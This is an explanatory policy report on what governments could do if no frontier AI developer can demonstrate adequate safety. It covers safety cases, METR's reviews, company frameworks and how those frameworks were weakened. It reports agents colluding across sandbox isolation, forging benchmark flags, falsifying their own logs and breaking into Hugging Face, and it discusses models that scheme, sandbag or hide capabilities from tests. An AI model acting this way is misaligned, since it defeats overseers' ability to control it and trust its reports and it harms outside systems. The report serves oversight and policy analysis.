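# Governance options if no AI developer can demonstrate adequate safety

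## What adequate safety means and why developers may fall short

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Many proposals for governing them rest on an affirmative safety requirement, a rule that forbids an activity until the developer has shown that its risk is acceptable. The burden of proof falls on the company, as it does on the operator of a nuclear plant. If no developer can meet that burden, the rule creates a de facto moratorium, halting the whole industry even though no law orders a halt, unless the government chooses an alternative. Which alternatives make sense depends a good deal on what the developers failed to show, and why.

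### What a developer has to hand in

The usual way to demonstrate adequate safety is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear operators, aerospace companies and railways already write them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace the practice to industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that a company could follow every design rule without thinking through the safety of the whole system.

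The developer writes the safety case. A reviewer, inside or outside the company, checks the reasoning and some of the evidence. Then someone with authority, such as a board of directors or a regulator, decides whether the system can be built or used. In nuclear power, the regulator must approve the case before granting a licence to build or operate. The case states an objective (how safe the system must be), the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope (the conditions under which the case holds). Reviewers start from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

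Whether an AI system is adequately safe depends on the safety objective, and nobody has settled what that should be. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case in which risk becomes unacceptable at one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a whole deployment, but leaves the size of the catastrophe open. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) uses a 0.25% limit on the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent loss of control over the future) at any point in its life. The figure is his guess at what typical moral views would accept. Because these limits cover different harms over different periods, a regulator who sets a risk tolerance has to specify both the harm and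 the period. A safety case strong enough to meet a limit as low as Greenblatt's is called a high-assurance safety case.

Some engineers distrust safety cases altogether. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics think they create a false sense of assurance. After analysing the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, Charles Haddon-Cave proposed turning safety cases into "risk cases", so that reviewers would look for failures. Clymer and colleagues want both a safety case and a risk case. An outside team would write the risk case against the model, with at least as much expert effort as went into the safety case, and the evaluator would decide after considering both.

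Outside review of frontier AI still falls well short of that. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's text and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions. A few weeks later, it gave METR a private version of its report and extensive non-public data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and kept the right to redact non-public information.

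### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds, and illustrate them by asking how one might show that a robber will not steal a diamond.

- **Inability:** the model could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting. The robber is an infant who cannot walk yet.
- **Control:** the model might manage it if it were free to act, but monitoring and restrictions prevent it. The robber is in jail.
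- **Trustworthiness:** the model could do it and will not, because it reliably behaves as its developer intends. The robber is firmly committed to obeying the law.
- **Deference:** an AI adviser at least as credible as a human judge says that the model is safe. The owner has hired a security service and takes the manager's word.

Inability arguments are the most practiced kind. A red team, whose job is to think like attackers, lists the ways a model or its users could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted them. Nobody can safely test whether a model will build a bioweapon, so the team designs harmless proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not do the real task either. The developer then trains the model on human demonstrations of those tasks, in case it has been hiding or underusing its abilities, and checks that it still fails. If it fails by a wide margin, the argument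 is very strong.

However, the margin shrinks as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate this kind of argument "strong" for the confidence it can give and "weak" for scalability, or how well it extends to more useful systems. An AI that could do half of the cognitive work in a large economy could probably also earn money and copy itself across the internet, which is one of the things the tests are meant to rule out. In March 2024 they could still write that evaluations strongly suggested no existing system could escape to an unmonitored server. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems.

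Once the inability argument fails, the developer has to rely on the other arguments, and in 2024 Buhl and colleagues judged that none of these had well-established methods. Developers have begun relying on them anyway. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, where misalignment means pursuing aims the developer did not intend. This is a trustworthiness argument. Another of the report's main claims is closer to a control argument: harm from several kinds of misalignment "is likely to be mitigated". Anthropic lists as limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. Either error would weaken the evidence for both claims.

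### Training, internal deployment and release

A safety case always concerns a particular activity, and a rule has to name the activity it forbids. *Training* is building the model. *Internal deployment* is the developer's own use of the model, including to build the next one. A *limited release* gives access to a few chosen outsiders, and a *general release* gives access to almost anyone.

Access to Anthropic's 2026 models ranged from internal use only to general release. The company kept one model, "Model 2", for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described it as apparently more powerful than the best model the company had released. Anthropic released another model in two forms. It offered Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and gave a small number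 of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted.

A rule about release alone would not have applied to Model 2. It would also miss much of the danger Anthropic sees, since the company considers catastrophic harm from misalignment unlikely in external use compared with internal use. A rule about training would cover the most, but it requires a safety case for a model that does not exist yet, so the developer has to argue from forecasts and earlier models. Clymer and colleagues wrote their framework for deployment, including internal deployment, and thought that others could adapt it to decisions about whether to continue training. A developer could easily demonstrate adequate safety for one activity but not for another.

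### Why a high-assurance case may be out of reach

On 23 January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, published a forecast about a scenario in which, within four years, a company builds and uses AI that outdoes the best human experts at virtually every task a person can do remotely. He gave the company a less than 20% chance of making high-assurance safety cases for both that model and the dangerous ones leading up to it.

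Part of Greenblatt's reasoning is that a control argument is worth little if a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are easy to steal, because anyone who copies them can run the model with every safeguard removed. He thinks a high-assurance case would very likely require the top level of the think tank RAND's security scale, at which a company can withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He doubted that any company would reach that level in four years, particularly without crippling its productivity.

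The larger part concerns scheming, in which a model has aims its developers never intended, hides them, and waits for a good moment to act. A scheming model would behave well in tests, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a model is not scheming. Greenblatt might lower his probability of scheming to around 3% if the evidence turned out about as well as one could hope, with a favourable architecture, reassuring experiments and good behaviour. He thinks there is only about a 15% chance of the evidence turning out that well.

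A probability of 3% is odds of about 1 to 32, and 0.25% is odds of 1 to 399, so the two differ by a factor of a little over 12, which Greenblatt puts at 13 to 1. The developer therefore needs either further evidence that is 12 or 13 times likelier to appear if the model is safe than if it is scheming, or control measures that reduce the danger from a scheming model by the same factor. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction through control would be infeasible at a price a competitive company could pay, and about a 25% chance that a fourfold reduction would be. A tenfold reduction would bring 3% down to roughly 0.3%, still slightly above the 0.25% limit. That limit also has to cover stolen weights and insiders who use the AI to seize power, so the risk from scheming has to be below 0.25%.

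These inputs are all one researcher's judgement, and the required factor depends heavily on the starting estimate. It is about 100 for someone who starts at 20%, but only 2 for someone who starts at 0.5%. Greenblatt says that estimates of scheming will be highly sensitive to what people believed beforehand. The factor also depends on the limit. With a 1% limit, the same starting estimate of 3% requires a factor of only about 3. Greenblatt agrees that a case for a 5% limit looks more feasible, though he thinks it would still need the top level of security.

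The developer also has to convince an auditor. An expert who spent a long time with all the evidence might be satisfied that the model is safe, even if the company could not write a thorough argument for its safety that an outsider could check and find free of important errors. Greenblatt considers producing such an argument substantially harder than having enough evidence. He also points out that an 80% chance of being safe is much easier to reach than an 80% chance of being very confident of safety. A developer may therefore have a perfectly safe model and still fail the test, so a regulator who treats every failure as proof of danger will sometimes be wrong without knowing when.

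Greenblatt did not expect any of the companies to pause on its own if it lacked a safety case, because the pause would probably last many years and leave the company unable to compete. He also argued that a company notably more careful than its rivals probably should not pause in many circumstances, since it could use its models to reduce the risk from other companies' models. He excluded the case in which one or more governments impose a pause on all major developers at once.

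### The reply: AI labour and a slower pace

The forecast assumes four years. Developers could try to find more time, or they might use AI systems to do more safety research in the time they have. Greenblatt estimated the gain under assumptions he considered optimistic: one year with AI that triples the rate of research, another with AI that multiplies it by ten, and half the benefit lost to delays and friction. That gives about six extra years' worth of work, five of them from the tenfold systems. But those systems would be capable enough to sabotage the research, so the company would first need a safety case for them, which would be nearly as hard to make as the one for the model in question.

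Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most prominent defender of the view that developers can bring the risk low enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) grants that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, "but with the right choices, we can make them very small." He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also wants the industry to slow down enough to get through the current period safely.

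Amodei's and Greenblatt's views conflict less than they seem to. Greenblatt's figure is conditional on short timelines, and a slower pace would lengthen them. Amodei is talking about how small the risk can become. Whether a company could *demonstrate* that to a sceptical reviewer is a separate question, and "very small" doesn't give the reviewer a number to hold the company to.

### What has changed since January 2025

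Greenblatt's four-year period ends in January 2029, and nearly two years of it have passed. When it began, he wrote that no company's published framework came close to clearly committing to make high-assurance cases. Anthropic has since moved towards publishing risk reports instead. It set out what it saw as the existing level of risk in a pilot report in October 2025, and said that it was not offering a safety case. Its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now has chapters on risk reports and their external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

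The ratings have not improved. In April 2026 Anthropic still judged the overall risk from the Mythos Preview model to be very low, but admitted to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security that reflected a standard of rigour "insufficient for more capable future models". By August, Axios reported, the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In November METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, and an inability argument depends on models staying below thresholds of this kind.

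Paul Christiano, formerly head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and now on OpenAI's board, is one of three researchers whose estimates Greenblatt expected to be roughly in line with his own. Speaking for himself in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover within the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year if development does not slow. He considers security at the frontier developers too weak, and thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. His 10% is forty times the risk Greenblatt would ideally allow the entire industry for all time. It is only an informed guess, but people who hold such views would not sign a high-assurance safety case this year.

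In early 2025, Greenblatt said that few AI companies had publicly and officially suggested that slowing down for safety might ever be good, but the head of one AI company is now proposing legislation that would limit the pace of development.

### The options

A legislature, regulator or international body whose test no developer has passed could:

- keep the standard, revise it, or grant a waiver, an open and reasoned decision to let an activity go ahead although it fails the standard;
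- refuse permission until a developer shows that its model is safe;
- set a capability cap at a level where inability arguments still hold;
- grant provisional approval, which is limited in scope or time and lapses unless the developer supplies stated evidence;
- let development continue and require developers to disclose the risk;
- require developers to spend a set share of their resources on safety;
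- agree with other countries to pause or slow development.

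## Establishing that no developer meets the standard

If a regulator asks every frontier developer for a safety case and rejects every case, the models may well be dangerous. One or more companies may also have argued badly, the regulator may have written a poor test, or nobody may yet know how to produce the evidence it asks for. The rejections alone don't show which explanation is correct, and the explanations require different responses. A government that acts without finding out why the cases failed could halt an industry over a badly worded requirement, or weaken a sound standard because one company was careless.

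### Telling the explanations apart

When the fault lies with one developer, a reviewer can usually identify it, such as a missing experiment, an unsupported step or the lack of a safeguard that rivals use. The company can fix it with existing knowledge. In its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review, expecting Anthropic to change the public version along the same lines. In such cases, a regulator should refuse that developer, tell it what is missing and let it resubmit, without changing the standard or stopping other companies.

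To know that only one company fails, though, the regulator has to put the others through the same procedure. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) resulted from a pilot of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts).

A regulator can detect a badly specified test by trying it on systems whose status is already clear, such as an old, weak model that nobody thinks could cause a catastrophe and a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. If the weak model fails or the misbehaving one passes, the test needs repair. Another warning sign is that competent reviewers reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, often because the standard doesn't define words like "severe" or "acceptable".

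Tests also become too easy as models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not find one without more hard tasks. An inability argument based on those tasks alone would have failed, yet METR still judged from the available evidence that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. When a test becomes too easy, the right response is to write a better one without changing the risk tolerance.

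If the science is the obstacle, developers using different methods get stuck at the same step, as do outsiders with good access, and extra staff and better paperwork don't help. METR encountered something similar when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also significantly uncertain about it. A government has to choose between refusing everyone, capping capability and accepting some of the risk only when the science is the obstacle.

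### What developers have promised

Much of the evidence about the industry as a whole concerns what companies have promised, which is easier to compare than how safe their models are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, which are their published policies for identifying, measuring and limiting catastrophic risk. The researchers, from SaferAI, rated each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Two of them did the scoring and two others reviewed it.

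The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

That last figure, which Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling, helps explain the low scores. On governance (who decides, who can object, who audits), the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%, so most companies left out things that another company had already written down. On risk analysis, the ceiling was 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from older industries, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need practices that are still being developed. Among the measures for reducing risk, the weakest were the processes for assuring that developers keep control of their models, with a median of 6%. The governance gap looks like the companies' own failure, while the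 weakness on loss of control looks more like a limit of the science, though the low medians suggest that most companies could have done better there too.

One criterion asked whether a company had committed to stop development if it could not get its safeguards up to the required level. Nobody scored above 50%, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. The four companies at 50% had each left a gap:

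- **OpenAI** promised to halt further development at its critical capability thresholds, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.
- **Anthropic** promised to pause training of more capable models, and used weaker language about deployment.
- **Meta** promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat.
- **xAI** wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

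Meta's condition matters a good deal if every developer fails at once, because a model no more dangerous than its rivals does not uniquely enable anything. OpenAI and Anthropic also had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors did. Such clauses let each company cite the others as a reason to continue.

The scores are weak evidence of whether any particular model is safe. Stelling and colleagues took the documents at face value, so a company that breaks its promises can score well, and a careful company scores badly if its framework is thin. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's properties and test results, after committing to share evaluation results. They also scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The study does show, however, that none of the twelve companies had stated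 its risk tolerance as a probability of harm of a given severity, so a reviewer could not have checked a safety case against the company's own limit.

### What an incident proves

A single counterexample disproves a claim that something cannot happen. OpenAI's agents provided a large one in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the events for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

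OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed that they could see one another's activity in a shared software repository, and used it as a message board.

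OpenAI had intended to keep these agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to forge the flags, but expected the scorer to check the records of their actions and disqualify them, so they also developed ways to falsify those records. OpenAI had never implemented such a check. METR found faked entries, all small-scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

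*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

The incident refutes three claims that a safety case might have made about these models in this setting, however well they had behaved before. OpenAI's barriers did not keep the agents apart (a control claim). The agents did not stay within their assigned tasks, even though their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical (a trustworthiness claim). They also ran their own code on a real company's servers (an inability claim).

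The attack proves much less about other models and settings. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had turned off its cybersecurity filters for the test. METR thought those filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. A regulator could reasonably reject OpenAI's safety case for internal testing on this evidence and still be unsure about the public product.

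OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two organisations agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check the proposed fixes, though it acknowledges these could take weeks or months. Even in the narrower investigation it did carry out, the transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

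The incident offers some support for each of the three diagnoses. OpenAI's isolation was faulty, which is one developer's failure, and the benchmark contained impossible tasks, which is a fault in the test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, points out that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and argues that every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it. If he is right, better isolation at OpenAI would not solve the problem. A regulator could check by testing other developers' models on the same impossible tasks under secure conditions.

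### Embedded evaluators

A reviewer who sees only what the developer selects may not know how much is missing. METR began its investigation with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the limitations, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR then significantly expanded and revised its findings.

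Embedded evaluators, independent assessors with employee-like access to a developer's work, are meant to solve this problem. Their job is to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Perez notes that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to hosting evaluators the same day.

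To do that, they need the unreleased models, the raw chains of thought, the training records, staff who are free to talk, and the ability to search the company's systems themselves. At OpenAI, METR could request datasets but could not directly access the infrastructure that held them or query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. Access is also not enough without expertise and consistent methods, as Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, argued in remarks reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Solaiman added that reproducing a test may require the model's weights.

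Anthropic has since announced two main arrangements. On 18 September, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees now work with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

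These terms are better than the earlier ones. As recently as September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's (2026) summary of its evaluation of Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic can still use its right to redact to remove important evidence. METR could freely share the highest-level conclusions about risk from its November assessment of research acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a fair reason to keep it from the public, but a regulator deciding whether a whole industry has failed needs the unredacted version. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence.

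Financial interests are the obvious threat to evaluators' independence. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the July investigation, although it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the technology regardless of its contract terms. A public body could collect a levy from developers and assign the evaluators itself, so that evaluators would not lose their next contract for giving a harsh verdict. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

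Evaluators can also lose independence without being paid. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. In the OpenAI report, METR said it was aware that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions.

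Gyges is right that embedded evaluators lack the authority of the bank supervisors Amodei compares them to. A bank supervisor has a public authority behind it, and a bank cannot simply ask it to leave. But it goes too far to say that METR cannot be independent at all. METR published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would have had good reason to leave out.

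### How often a review gets it wrong

Even an independent reviewer with full access will make mistakes. For example, if 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, a review that catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 30% of the safe ones would pass 2 dangerous models and fail 27 safe ones.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous models | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Safe models | 63 | 27 | 90 |
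| All models | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Of the 65 models that pass, 2 are dangerous, or about 3%. Of the 35 that fail, 27 are safe. The review has therefore blocked a lot of harmless models and still let through far more danger than a strict standard would permit. To get the dangerous share of approved models down to 0.25%, with 63 safe models still passing, the review could miss only about 0.16 dangerous models per hundred submitted. That means catching about 98.4% of them. (This share equals the chance that an approved model causes a catastrophe only if every dangerous model that slips through goes on to cause one.)

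If the review fails more safe models without catching more dangerous ones, the dangerous share of approved models goes up. That share also depends heavily on how common dangerous models are among those reviewed. If only 1 in 100 is dangerous, the same review leaves a dangerous share of about 0.3%, close to the target. Nobody knows how common dangerous models are at the frontier, so a regulator can't work out how good its review needs to be without making a contestable assumption.

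Allowing resubmission makes a dangerous model more likely to pass. If such a model has a 20% chance of passing one review, and its developer can submit it three times unchanged, it has about a 49% chance of passing at least once, assuming the reviewers' errors are independent. A regulator should therefore require new evidence or a changed model before conducting another review.

The same arithmetic helps to interpret a unanimous failure. If five developers all have safe models and the reviewers' errors are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so bad luck is a poor explanation. But if the errors come from a single flaw in the test, the same flaw could fail all five models, and the chance of a unanimous failure could be as high as 30%. Before concluding that no developer can meet the standard, the regulator should run the test on models it already knows to be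 safe or unsafe.

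## Keeping, revising or waiving a standard nobody meets

If a regulator has tried its test on models it already knows to be safe or unsafe and found the test sound, but no developer passes, it will soon come under pressure to change the standard. It can keep the standard and refuse permission, revise the standard because it has learned that the standard was wrong, or grant a waiver, which lets the activity go ahead while the standard stays in place.

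A revision and a waiver can both permit the same model, but they leave different records. Suppose the limit is a 0.25% chance of catastrophe, and the best estimate for a model is 2%. If the government raises the limit to 2%, the model complies, and in a few years hardly anyone may remember that the limit was lower. If it grants a waiver, the model still fails the standard, and anyone can see that the government has accepted eight times the risk it considers tolerable.

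METR proposed something close to an open waiver in 2023, when it introduced the idea behind today's safety frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on that idea and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, quotes the original wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the proposal, a developer might in some scenarios continue scaling if it considered its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger. But it should tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that "their scaling is no longer safe".

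### Telling an honest revision from a lower bar

A useful way to judge a change to the standard is to ask whether the regulator would have made it if one developer had passed. In that case, the regulator would probably have told the others to catch up. But correcting a test that fails harmless models is worth doing however many developers pass.

A fair objection to this test is that keeping the standard means giving up more when nobody meets it. When one company passes, the public can have the benefits of AI at low risk, but when nobody passes, refusal means giving up the benefits of every new model. Universal failure doesn't make the models any less dangerous, though, so it is a reason to consider a waiver, not to declare that the old limit was wrong.

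A revision should also rest on new evidence about the danger, not on how hard the standard is to meet. Who requests the revision matters too. Developers know their systems best, so a request from one of them can be sound, but Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, warns that regulated companies tend to propose standards they can already meet.

Finally, a regulator that believes in its revision can keep reporting results against the old figure. Anthropic does something similar with its voluntary safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps former goals in their original wording, so outsiders can compare results with the original promises. One goal, set in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, was to build an internal system that would match or beat the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme at finding ways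 around the company's safeguards. Anthropic reported completing it in October.

### How a standard falls without an announcement

A company or regulator can accept more risk without raising a stated limit. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments between versions of their frameworks, and that outsiders cannot easily tell such weakening from legitimate adaptation without a change log. Anthropic publishes a change log, which is partly why so many of the examples here are from Anthropic.

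Raising the threshold that triggers an obligation is the easiest change to overlook. In May 2025, Anthropic promised that once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, it would make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. It dropped that threshold in February 2026. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, a model crosses the automated-research threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. If progress stays steady, the second condition isn't met, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it has found hard to define. It also added a separate,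 earlier threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, but there it commits only to reporting on the risk; it recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" for safety.

A developer can also narrow its definition of harm. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the February rewrite removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. In May 2025, the month it activated stronger safeguards, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to withstand. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. Karnofsky has since written that stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available.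 Only the official reason would justify a revision, because it concerns the level of risk rather than the difficulty of meeting the standard.

A regulator may also keep the limit and accept weaker evidence that a developer has met it. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced a required sixfold safety buffer in its testing method with more general requirements, because the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure. The update also required an affirmative argument that a model was far enough below each threshold, so it did not simply weaken the standard. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects that reviewers in a formal regime would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let progress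 continue, and that companies would carry on dangerously with official approval.

Finally, the regulated company may itself define the key term in a standard. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. A company that weakens its framework may therefore reduce its legal obligations.

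### Comparing with rivals instead of a limit

Stelling and colleagues warn that clauses about competitors in developers' frameworks could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. In a footnote to its May 2025 policy, for example, Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Its 2023 exception was much narrower. Williams and Freund quote it as covering an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor so reckless that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe.

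OpenAI adopted its own version in April 2025, which drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. This is tighter than Anthropic's clause in one respect, because the rival must already have released the system. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

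The reasoning behind these clauses works better for some harms than for others. If a would-be attacker can already get help from one company's unguarded model, a second unguarded model may add fairly little risk. But with misalignment, each company's models are a separate source of danger. Suppose five developers each run an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 4.9%. If one developer stops and the others don't change their behaviour, the chance falls to about 3.9%. Each developer could therefore remove about a fifth of the total risk by stopping, even though its rivals account for most of it.

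Williams and Freund add that an escape clause gives a company an incentive to argue that its contribution is small even when it isn't. A regulator can still publish comparisons between companies, but it should decide each case against the absolute limit.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that if it could not show that it had the required safeguards, "we will restrict model deployment and further scaling". On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that did not include this commitment. The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. The company now recommends, but does not promise, security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. As Williams and Freund stress, Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in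 place. It has since made four smaller updates to the policy, and the July version was still current on its policy page in December.

Two promises to delay remain, both limited to models that cross the automated-research threshold. Anthropic will delay as needed to make a strong safety argument if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay as needed to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. The policy therefore doesn't commit Anthropic to delay if several companies are close together and none can make the argument. Where neither promise applies, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

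Anthropic's policy includes a process that resembles a waiver, except that the company grants it to itself. If comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the risk report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body the company consults on the policy. The company must also describe what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

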